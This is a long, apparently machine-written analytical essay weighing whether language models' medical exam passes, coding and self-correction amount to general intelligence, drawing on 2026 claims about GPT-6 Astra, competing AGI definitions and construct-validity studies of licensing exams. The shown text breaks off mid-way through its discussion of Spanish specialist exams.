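# Do medical exams, coding and self-reflection show general intelligence in language models?

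## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with broad competence at about the human level, rather than one that can only play chess or read X-rays. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of AGI research, recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that in the 1990s people took anyone who talked of building real thinking machines for "a nutcase". Thirty years later, language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have led people to argue about whether such a machine already exists. The best of these models pass medical exams, write working software and comment on their own answers in ways that look like self-examination. Some people take these abilities as signs of an early AGI, while others accept the same results but don't draw that conclusion.

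The dispute intensified on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day look back on the model as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has achieved AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra itself qualifies.

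He was vaguer about what exactly had arrived. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that AGI no longer triggers anything in a contract (OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to contain such a clause) and is more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI is now a marketing term. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from just before the launch, Brockman guessed that most people's threshold for AGI falls somewhere between the previous model and the next one.

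Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that AGI had arrived with Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Huang had declared AGI twice before, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). In March he offered a test for it, the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he did not mention that test in September. Roytburg asked Gil Luria, a technology analyst, whether Astra could build such a company. Luria thought it was possible in theory but "a hypothetical" until somebody sees it happen.

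Neither man named a test that Astra had passed or a threshold it had crossed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes the same complaint but admits that researchers have no generally accepted test. The closest thing to one at the launch was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Brockman advertised Astra's near-perfect score. But ARC Prize, the foundation that built the games, had warned beforehand that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated the point in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*: "we are not claiming that it is AGI."

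Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, was blunter. He replied to Huang within hours that he had given "no evidence and no definitions", and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang does have one, as does Brockman, which is a reason to ask them for evidence but is not evidence that they are wrong. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* found Huang's post closer to marketing than to measurement, but also accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, because several of the ten tasks he now wants from an AGI look more like superintelligence. That accusation has some merit, since one of the tasks is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which most well-educated adults could not do.

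Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports a different objection from Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney. She holds that nobody can judge the claim without a stable definition and a way to measure it, and that a high score on a test shows only strong performance on that test. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

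The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI." As an example, he said that he had spent three hours that weekend supervising GPT-5.6 as it moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, though it did succeed. This is weaker evidence about Astra, because GPT-5.6 is its predecessor. Goertzel, who did use Astra, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, faster but without a creative spark.

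### Models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its input is a stretch of text, and its output is a probability for every word that might come next (strictly, for every "token", which is a word or a piece of one). Developers start with random values for the function's internal numbers and an enormous body of text, including much of the public internet. They feed in a passage, look at the probability *p* that the function gave to the word that actually came next, and calculate a penalty of −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Then they adjust the internal numbers so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller, and repeat this over trillions of words.

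Predicting the next word can draw on medical knowledge. Suppose a case report breaks off at "the biopsy confirmed a diagnosis of". A function can give the right word a high probability if its numbers encode, in some form, how symptoms and diseases go together. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that good prediction requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. But a function can also predict the word because that report was in its training text, and the two cases look the same from the outside.

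A reasoning model is a language model that has been trained further on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the training strengthens the patterns of steps that led to right answers. The resulting model works at length on hard questions, dropping an approach that fails and trying another. The most capable models available, called frontier models, now work this way. This training helps directly with programming, because tests make success easy to check, but tact with a patient is much harder to score. The training may also make a model habitually write phrases like "wait, that's wrong" simply because answers that contain them are right more often.

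An agent is a model that acts as well as answers. The software around it, called the harness, gives it observations (such as a screenshot or an error message), keeps its notes and carries out the actions it picks, repeating this until the task is finished. OpenAI reports that Astra, working as an agent, can draft a tax return from a wage form or lay out a circuit board. The harness can make a large difference. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% at best with a plain harness, and 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that people use notebooks and calculators too, so it is not obvious why a machine should have to do without such aids. That seems right, but it means that a score describes the model and harness together rather than the model alone.

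A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. It is saturated when the best models all score near the top, so it no longer separates them. The results table in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, includes an example. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, six models from three companies all score between 92.6% and 96.0%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models must carry out jobs at a computer's command line, the same six range from 19.1% to 57.9%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks second on the science questions but last at the command line, which could not be predicted from the science scores alone.

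Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It makes a test of skill more like a test of memory. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, scored 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the training data might have covered those flaws, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version and Sol scored 5.5%. The newer flaws may just be harder to exploit, so the drop does not prove contamination. Astra also kept a large lead on them, so its advantage over Sol did not come only from memory. Still, a reader who took Sol's 78.5% as a measure of general skill at attacking software would have expected it to score much higher than 5.5% on the newer flaws.

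### From one ability to general competence

People who see general intelligence in today's models seldom spell out how they get there from the abilities. Brockman comes fairly close in the Stratechery interview. He remembers the first week after GPT-4, a model that finished training in 2022, was ready to use. Here was a system that gave sensible answers to any question and "got a 5 on AP Bio", the top mark in a college-level biology exam for American school pupils, and he felt sure that it would change the world over the coming years. He did not say that GPT-4 was AGI. But an exam mark impresses people because of what it means when a student earns it. Written out, the reasoning has four steps:

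1. The model passes medical exams (or writes working code, or reflects on its output).
2. In people, this ability goes with broad competence.
3. What makes the ability a sign of competence in people also holds for models.
4. So the model is broadly competent.

A student who passes a medical licensing exam has normally spent years with teachers and patients, and the exam tests a small part of what they learned. Examiners can ask about the dose of a drug and trust that the candidate can also examine a child or notice that a patient is hiding something, because people learn all of these skills in the same long training. A language model has learned from textbooks but not from working with patients. Its exam score is a sign of wider medical competence only if whatever produces the right answers also works outside the exam.

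In people, coding skill is if anything a stronger sign of broader ability. Someone who can write a working program can usually also find out what the customer wants, notice when a request makes no sense and stick to a plan for a month. Developers train models heavily on the coding skills that a program can grade. People can investigate whether this training also improves the other skills, but the question is still open.

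Reflection is harder to judge because premise 1 is ambiguous. Every current model produces sentences such as "I made a mistake in the second step." If "reflects" means only that, nobody will deny the premise. If it means that the model inspected its own work and found the mistake, the premise already includes a good part of the conclusion. The first reading is safer, because the sentence alone is not enough to tell whether the model checked its work. A person who says this has usually noticed a slip, but a model's training text contains a vast number of such sentences, written by people who had noticed their own slips, so the model could produce one without noticing anything.

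Few people still dispute premise 1 on the thin reading. Johnson grants that Astra may have remarkable new capabilities, and Halperin calls current models "astounding" but denies that they are AGI. Premise 2 has exceptions, such as brilliant programmers who can do little else, but employers and licensing boards rely on it every day, usually without problems.

Premise 3, the carry-over from people to models, is where the two sides disagree. A person who multiplies eight-digit numbers in seconds is probably good with numbers in general. The same inference fails for a pocket calculator, which multiplies faster but was built only for arithmetic and can do nothing else. Language models are plainly not that narrow, and the case for premise 3 begins there. Agüera y Arcas argues that language is a special task because a system that masters it gains a much wider capacity, and that linguistic and reasoning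 abilities cannot be cleanly separated in language models. They can be separated in people, since brain damage can take away speech and leave a person able to do mathematics and play chess.

If Agüera y Arcas is right, models may be more general than their training task suggests, but their abilities are also related to one another differently from people's. An exam is informative about a human candidate because of how people's abilities are related. A defender of premise 3 therefore cannot assume that the same pattern holds in models, and needs evidence of how models perform on tasks that resemble the exam less and less.

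If premise 3 is false, the exam, the code or the remark about a mistake is poor evidence of broad competence, though the model may still have it. Premise 3 may also be partly true. For example, a coding score could be a good guide to how well a model does short programming jobs but a bad guide to how well it runs a project. Johnson objects to this premise. Walsh disputes the conclusion directly, arguing that if there are enough simple things Astra cannot do, it is not general, whatever its scores.

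### What "proto-AGI" adds

Many people who find "AGI" too strong use "proto-AGI" instead. Bauschard, who writes about education, called Astra "proto-AGI" the day after its release. He credited the model with a major advance in computer use and rapid learning, but saw no proof of robust human-level intelligence across the whole range of real life.

The prefix makes the claim more modest, because it implies that the competence is early and incomplete, but it also makes the claim much harder to refute. Although Walsh's finding his eight-year-old's task would count against calling Astra an AGI, anyone who called it a proto-AGI could reply that some pieces were always missing. Whether Astra is an early AGI is also hard to judge now, because it depends on what comes later and on how much of it descends from Astra. Bauschard concedes that Brockman's talk of an era is hard to falsify, and points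 out that the first smartphone began the smartphone era without every feature of today's phones. But people can identify the first smartphone only because they have seen the later ones.

Calling a language model an early, incomplete general intelligence can still be informative if the person who does so says in advance which abilities are missing and what result would show that more of the same training will not supply them. Without those conditions, the label also fits a chess engine, which came early, is incomplete, and is very good at something once considered a mark of clever people.

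## What counts as general intelligence

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology, but almost nobody noticed. A few years later, AI researchers looking for a book title came up with the same term. By then people used "artificial intelligence" for chess programs and spam filters. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested adding "general" to return to the field's original ambition.

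Legg and Goertzel used "artificial general intelligence" to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Morris, Legg and colleagues (2023) concede in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. "General" also combines three separate properties, which are breadth (how many kinds of task a system can attempt), performance (how well it does them) and the ability to learn tasks that nobody prepared it for. A pocket calculator has superhuman performance but almost no breadth, and it cannot learn. ChatGPT in its first months would attempt a sonnet, a contract or a diagnosis, but often did it badly. It could learn only within a conversation, because its parameters stopped changing when training ended.

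An exam mark measures performance on one kind of task. It is evidence of breadth and learning only if these accompany performance in models as they do in people, which is premise 3. The importance of that premise depends on the definition of AGI, because the main definitions emphasize different properties.

### Breadth and performance: the DeepMind levels

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, place systems on a grid. Along one side a system is either narrow (it does a clearly scoped set of tasks) or general (it does a wide range of non-physical tasks). Along the other side are five levels of performance:

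| Level | Threshold | Example of a narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
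| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question. For English prose, they are adults who are literate and fluent in English. For medicine, they would presumably be doctors. This makes the threshold higher than it looks, because every licensed doctor has passed the licensing exam. A model that barely passes has only matched the weakest doctors on that one task, and would need a much higher score to reach the 50th percentile.

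Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI", judging them Competent at short essays and simple coding but weaker at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They placed no model at the next level, "Competent AGI", which they suggested best matches many older ideas of AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean "Competent AGI", and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. On this view, a superhuman score on some task does not show how general a model is, since even the first AGI will have many such scores.

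Morris and colleagues also require general systems to handle metacognitive tasks, which concern thinking and learning. These include learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and understanding what other people believe and want. They include learning new skills because no developer can prepare a system for every use. They do not require consciousness, a body or a human way of thinking. Showing that a system can do the tasks is enough, even if no one puts it to use.

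The weak point is the phrase "most cognitive tasks". Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks or give a pass rate, saying only that the rate would be very high but probably below 100%. A model could therefore qualify even if it failed a single task that any child can do, such as Walsh expects to find. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to treating generality as all or nothing and propose five levels of it. This seems an improvement, because a system that masters medicine and programming but cannot book a train ticket is hard to classify as simply general or not general.

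DeepMind has since started work on the missing list. In March 2026 a second framework, which Legg also co-wrote, split cognition into ten faculties, from perception and attention to social cognition. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties where tests were most lacking. According to 虎嗅网's summary, current models beat most people at mathematics, factual recall and pattern recognition, but fall behind ordinary people at learning from new experience, keeping track of a long conversation and reading social situations.

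### Economic value

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". In the early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd takes this to mean that you would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition at their Virtuoso level, two levels above Competent. So a system could meet Legg's definition of AGI and still fall far short of OpenAI's.

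This definition is attractive because wages and prices already measure economic value. But some tasks that take intelligence, such as comforting a friend, have no clear price. "Work" might also include plumbing and nursing, which would require robots. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include such jobs, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. Evidence is also a problem, because a system can be capable of a job long before law and custom let people use it for that job.

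For a while, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI even more simply, as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) reject this criterion in *A Definition of AGI* because the iPhone has also earned billions without being intelligent. In April 2026, the companies replaced their contract's AGI condition with fixed dates.

Even OpenAI's own leaders do not agree on whether the company has reached AGI as its charter words it. About a week before the Astra launch, Altman told TIME that the company was not quite at AGI, but that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said it was 80% of the way there. Then Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. 虎嗅网 counts these as three answers within ten days.

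### Learning: Chollet's measure

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras and later the ARC tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure. A developer can buy skill at almost any fixed task with enough data or enough hand-written rules. What he calls intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows, and what it experiences, into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. His full formula uses the lengths of computer programs to measure the quantities involved, but the idea behind it is roughly this:

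intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of (skill reached × how far the task departs from what the system has met) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems with no relevant knowledge learn a card game to the same standard, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. The first is far more intelligent by this measure, even though they would do equally well in a tournament. The calculator scores zero for long division because its makers supplied the whole method, leaving it nothing to learn.

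An exam pass counts for least under this definition, which judges performance relative to the amount of training and how far the task differs from it. A model that passes a medical exam has trained on a huge number of medical texts, and the questions don't differ very much from what it has seen. A doctor who passes has read far less. The model's score therefore can't show how well it learns, though this doesn't mean that models learn badly in general.

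The formula is hard to apply to a language model, however, because nobody knows how to weigh trillions of words of training against a human childhood. In practice, people use tests on which prior knowledge should help little, such as ARC-AGI-3, and measure how quickly the test-taker learns during the test. The formula can rank systems, but it sets no threshold for AGI, so somebody would still have to choose one.

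### Ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". To measure this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists based on a century of research into which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. One standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. Each of their ten abilities counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

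| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
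| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Most of the test items are easy for people. To test memory storage, for example, a user might ask the system to repeat an address from earlier in the day, or to summarise the end of a novel draft it saw yesterday. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage and on avoiding hallucinations (invented facts). The largest gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 were in reasoning, mathematics and hearing.

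The list does not include clinical medicine, programming or reflection on one's own answers. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out specialised, economically valuable know-how because they wanted to measure the abilities underlying it. A model could therefore pass every medical exam and barely raise its score here, unless the same training also improved its reasoning or memory.

The project has not published a score for any later model. Its website listed only these two in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still uses the 2025 figures. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to score higher in a good harness, especially on memory, but strongly doubted that it would get full marks on every ability. Anyone can grade a model by hand with these tests, which makes the definition flexible, but two graders could reach different totals.

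A deeper worry is construct validity, the degree to which a test score supports the interpretation placed on it. Ten tests can stand in for a model's untested abilities only if premise 3 holds. If it fails, a model could score 100% and still lack an ability that no psychologist thought to test because every healthy adult has it. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers must check human tests before using them on machines. Todd also guesses that 100% would not be enough for AGI.

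### Jagged profiles and what an average hides

GPT-5's scores in that table range from full marks to zero. This kind of profile is usually called jagged, meaning that a system is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find similar or easier. Jaggedness makes any single total score hard to interpret.

Two systems can both score 90% overall but have different weaknesses. One might score nine out of ten on every ability, making it slightly weaker than a well-educated adult in each. The other might get full marks on nine abilities and zero on storing memories, so it cannot remember what it did the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this second system and call its condition a form of amnesia. They acknowledge that the total can mislead and recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside it.

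Multiplying the ten fractions instead of adding them would not fix the total. A single zero would make the whole score zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero despite the progress between them. A deaf adult could also score zero by losing all ten points for auditory processing, and it would be absurd to conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. A gap in memory does more damage because so many other abilities depend on memory. No way of combining the scores can reflect this until somebody works out which abilities depend on which, and the answer may be different for a machine.

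Strengths can also cover for weaknesses. Developers make up for missing long-term memory by giving the model a very long text to work from, and for unreliable recall by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", and predicted that the long-text one would fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. That prediction looks shakier now that copies of one model have reportedly worked on a project for days without needing a human kind of memory. According to *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a team of more than 1,000 copies of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, worked for eight days on a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop.

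Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, called the best models of April 2025 a "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often takes an expert to find out where they can be trusted. He acknowledged that much the same could be said of calculators, but replied that the models already did a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some that nobody had specifically trained them for.

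*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, November 2026) defines AGI as an AI that is "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as Mollick says, most actual jobs. He finds Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI by this standard. He gave it a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys and asked it to turn the keyboard into a game console, a task for which he could find no public instructions. Fable 5.2 read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the knob and joystick, and wrote six games that ran at the first attempt.

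Mollick also told the model to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model compared 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sales reps which parks and water projects were coming up for bids. For the newsletter, it read the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick teaches entrepreneurship and would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, so he learned only that it can write a good plan.

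He thought the model lacked taste and judgment. He asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, the second was a children's game about ringing bells, and its comments on the poems ignored what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each fault within minutes of being told about it but did not find any of them itself. In another trial, it had built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days when he told it to stop and polish the ones it had. According to 凤凰网, the model then set up a bureaucracy to do the polishing, with 87,000 words of rules.

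This is one man's judgment of tasks he picked himself, and he admits that he sometimes cannot tell whether the model is weak or he failed to say what he wanted. The examples still matter for the definitions, because taste and knowing when to stop are not listed among the ten abilities. A test designed around the gaps models had in 2025 could miss the ones they have in 2026.

### One model under each definition

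GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the September claims, is a useful test case because so many people have tried to classify it.

| Definition | What it requires | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | At least Emerging; Competent is arguable |
| OpenAI's charter | Better than humans at most economically valuable work | Not reached |
| Chollet | Efficient learning of unfamiliar tasks, with no threshold | Very strong on one test |
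| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten abilities | No published score |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten set tasks | Undecided |

On the DeepMind scale, the dispute is about whether any model has reached the Competent level. Todd said early in 2026 that none had. He thought nearly anyone could still beat the models at running a project for more than two or three days, doing simple web navigation and holding their own against a swindler. Astra has narrowed some of these gaps. Mollick found that it could work on one job for several days, and it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software. In OpenAI's own demonstration, it also asked for help at a sensible moment. Given the job of building a website for someone changing careers, Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into, while the previous model worked for 13 minutes without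 asking a question. Astra can safely be rated Emerging, but any higher rating is a matter of opinion, because without an agreed list of tasks nobody can say whether it now does most of them at the median level.

The economic definition gives the clearest answer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including a later version of Astra, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee. One research group is a small sample of the economy, but a system that outperformed humans at most valuable work should have had little trouble with these tasks.

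Chollet's measure is the most favourable to Astra. AGI Society notes that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. Walsh replies in Information Age that these games test fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because the "G" stands for "general".

For the ten abilities, the answer would depend on memory. If graders let Astra use a harness that keeps notes between sessions, it might earn many of the points GPT-5 missed. If they treat the notes as a contortion, it could still score zero on memory, which would cap its total at 90%.

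AGI Society compared Astra against a longer list of tests proposed over the years. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, its table has only the entry "Prior GPT evidence", so the results come from earlier models. The society also separates Astra's mathematical work from that of a stronger internal OpenAI model. The stronger model produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and Astra formalised and verified it. Because a company's achievements may be spread over several systems, a claim about one system should rest on what that system can do. The list also includes the coffee test, which Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes as requiring a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. A chatbot without a body fails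 this test, but the failure doesn't count under the DeepMind levels or the Hendrycks definition.

The most demanding entry comes from a bet. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, chose ten tasks and agreed that Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of them by that date, while Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, will give $20,000 if it cannot. Seven of the tasks are things that some competent people can do:

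- follow the plot of a new film
- answer questions about a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn a new video game within hours
- write legal briefs that cite only real cases
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three are a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery. A system that did all seven ordinary tasks would still need one of these to reach eight, and almost no human achieves any of them. Astra's results are relevant to the video game and the proofs, and perhaps the code, so they are far from demonstrating eight tasks. The bet's wording is also plural ("AI systems"), so Brundage might win with several specialised systems, none of them general. Doing eight of the ten tasks would be impressive, but a machine that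 fell short could still have the general intelligence of an ordinary adult.

### Where "proto-AGI" would fit

None of these definitions has a level called proto-AGI. "Emerging AGI" sounds closest, and it requires a system only to match or slightly beat an unskilled human. If "proto-AGI" means this, Astra qualifies, but so did ChatGPT in 2023, three years before Astra, even though it was unreliable at mathematics. Evidence from medical exams and working software isn't needed to show that Astra meets this standard.

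*How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) classifies the best models of its time as "Embryonic AGI", a level for systems that usually match or beat humans at specific benchmark tasks. Systems at the next level can fully replace humans in real-world tasks. Under this scheme, passing an exam is close to the definition of Embryonic AGI, so it is hardly evidence that a system will develop beyond that level.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) divides AGI into finer levels. "Weak" AGI performs at about the average human level. "Partial" AGI handles most tasks at expert level, with significant but limited autonomy. "Full" AGI does roughly all human intellectual work on its own, at expert level or beyond. Mollick's description of Fable 5.2 is close to "partial", which claims much more than "emerging" does. An excellent exam result and a working program would support that claim for parts of medicine and programming,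 but the claim covers most of what experts do.

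## What a medical exam score shows

Researchers have been giving language models medical exams since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The first version, which ran on GPT-3.5, scored at about the pass mark of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, combined 120 evaluations covering ten licensing exams in nine languages, and took 60% as a typical pass mark. GPT-3.5 averaged 56.3%, just below that mark, while GPT-4 averaged 82.7% and GPT-4o averaged 89.4%. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, reached 95.4%, though that figure comes from only two evaluations.

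Language models now have little room left to improve on general medical exams. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports a study in which Google's Gemini got 97.4% on US licensing questions. In *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination*, da Silva, Roeder and colleagues (2026) ran each model five times on the 2026 exam. GPT-5 averaged 94.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 93.9%, and neither average depended much on a lucky run.

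Specialist exams are harder. Kafagi, Atassi and Kafagi (2026), in *Performance of large language models*, tested language models on 240 questions from a private question bank for the British specialist exam in urology, where the pass mark is about 74%. Gemini 3 Pro (82.4%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (79.3%) and GPT-5.2 (76.1%) passed, and Grok 4.1 failed with 70.4%. None of them got more than 55% on children's urology. The overall scores are still far above the 35% that GPT-3.5 got on this exam in an earlier study. The models had to reply with only a letter and took less than a second on average, so they may have had little chance to reason.

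Models also do worse when the answer is in a picture. *Performance of multimodal large language models on image‐based surgical anatomy, anatomical pathology* covers 208 questions about medical images. In late 2025, GPT-5.1 got around three quarters of them right, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got fewer than half.

The claim that frontier models pass medical exams is right for general exams and mostly right for the specialist one. It is harder to establish what a pass shows.

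### What has to hold for a score to mean competence

Exam designers have worked on this problem for decades under the name of construct validity. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) applies two standard accounts of it to language models.

The psychologist Samuel Messick described two main ways a test score can mislead. The test can measure too little of the competence it is meant to cover, which he called construct underrepresentation. A written medical exam has this problem if candidates never have to examine a patient. Something other than the competence can also affect the score, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. Panic might affect a student's score, while a model's score might be affected by a copy of the question in its training data or a habit of choosing the longest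 option.

Michael Kane's account treats the meaning of a score as a chain of four inferences, which is only as strong as its weakest link:

1. **Scoring.** The mark correctly records how the candidate answered. In a multiple-choice exam this means comparing letters with an answer key, which works as well for a model as for a person.
2. **Generalization.** A candidate who got 90% on this paper would get about 90% on another paper of the same kind. For a model, this fails if it had seen the questions before, or if trivial changes to a question change its answer.
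3. **Extrapolation.** Candidates who do well on such papers also do well with patients. For a model, this depends on premise 3, the carry-over from people to models.
4. **Decision.** The result justifies doing something, such as granting a licence. This needs the first three steps and also some idea of what mistakes would cost.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues consider only the scoring step secure for the models they tested. They regard generalization as limited to those models and the questions used, and extrapolation as untested.

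Medical exams are better supported than many AI benchmarks, because examiners have gathered evidence about what the scores mean for people. García-Hidalgo and colleagues cite a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and about 48% set out to measure something whose definition is disputed. But the evidence about people's exam scores applies to models only if premise 3 is true, so using it to support premise 3 would be circular.

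### The Spanish exams of January 2026

Spain assigns specialist training places to medical graduates based on a single multiple-choice exam and their academic records. It holds parallel exams for nurses, psychologists and pharmacists. García-Hidalgo and colleagues gave the 839 valid questions from the January 2026 exams to GPT-5.2, at three levels of reasoning effort, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5. Each of these six setups answered the questions once with a neutral prompt and once with an expert prompt, making 12 configurations.

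The best configuration, GPT-5.2 at high effort with the neutral prompt, got 795 of the 839 questions right, or 94.8%. For each exam, the table gives the highest score by any configuration that answered the whole exam. This slightly overstates the models' performance because the best configuration varies by exam.

| Exam | Valid questions | Best configuration | Average candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
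| Medicine | 203 | 99.5% | 65.3% |
| Nursing | 220 | 90.9% | 55.9% |
| Psychology | 210 | 92.9% | No published figure |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 98.1% | 61.3% |

The candidates' figures count blank answers as wrong. Candidates sometimes leave a question blank because the exams deduct a point for each mistake, while the models answered every question. But blanks can't account for a gap this large. The best models know far more on these questions than the average aspiring specialist.

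The scores are much weaker evidence of which model knows more medicine. All 12 configurations correctly answered the same 81% of the comparable questions, so the ranking of the strongest ones depends on a few dozen questions. Each configuration took the exams only once, and another run might have changed parts of the ranking.

#### Which questions are hard

If the exam measures the same thing in models as in people, both should mostly struggle with the same questions. García-Hidalgo and colleagues ranked 828 questions by the share of candidates who got them right, then by the share of model configurations that did. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.40, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation.

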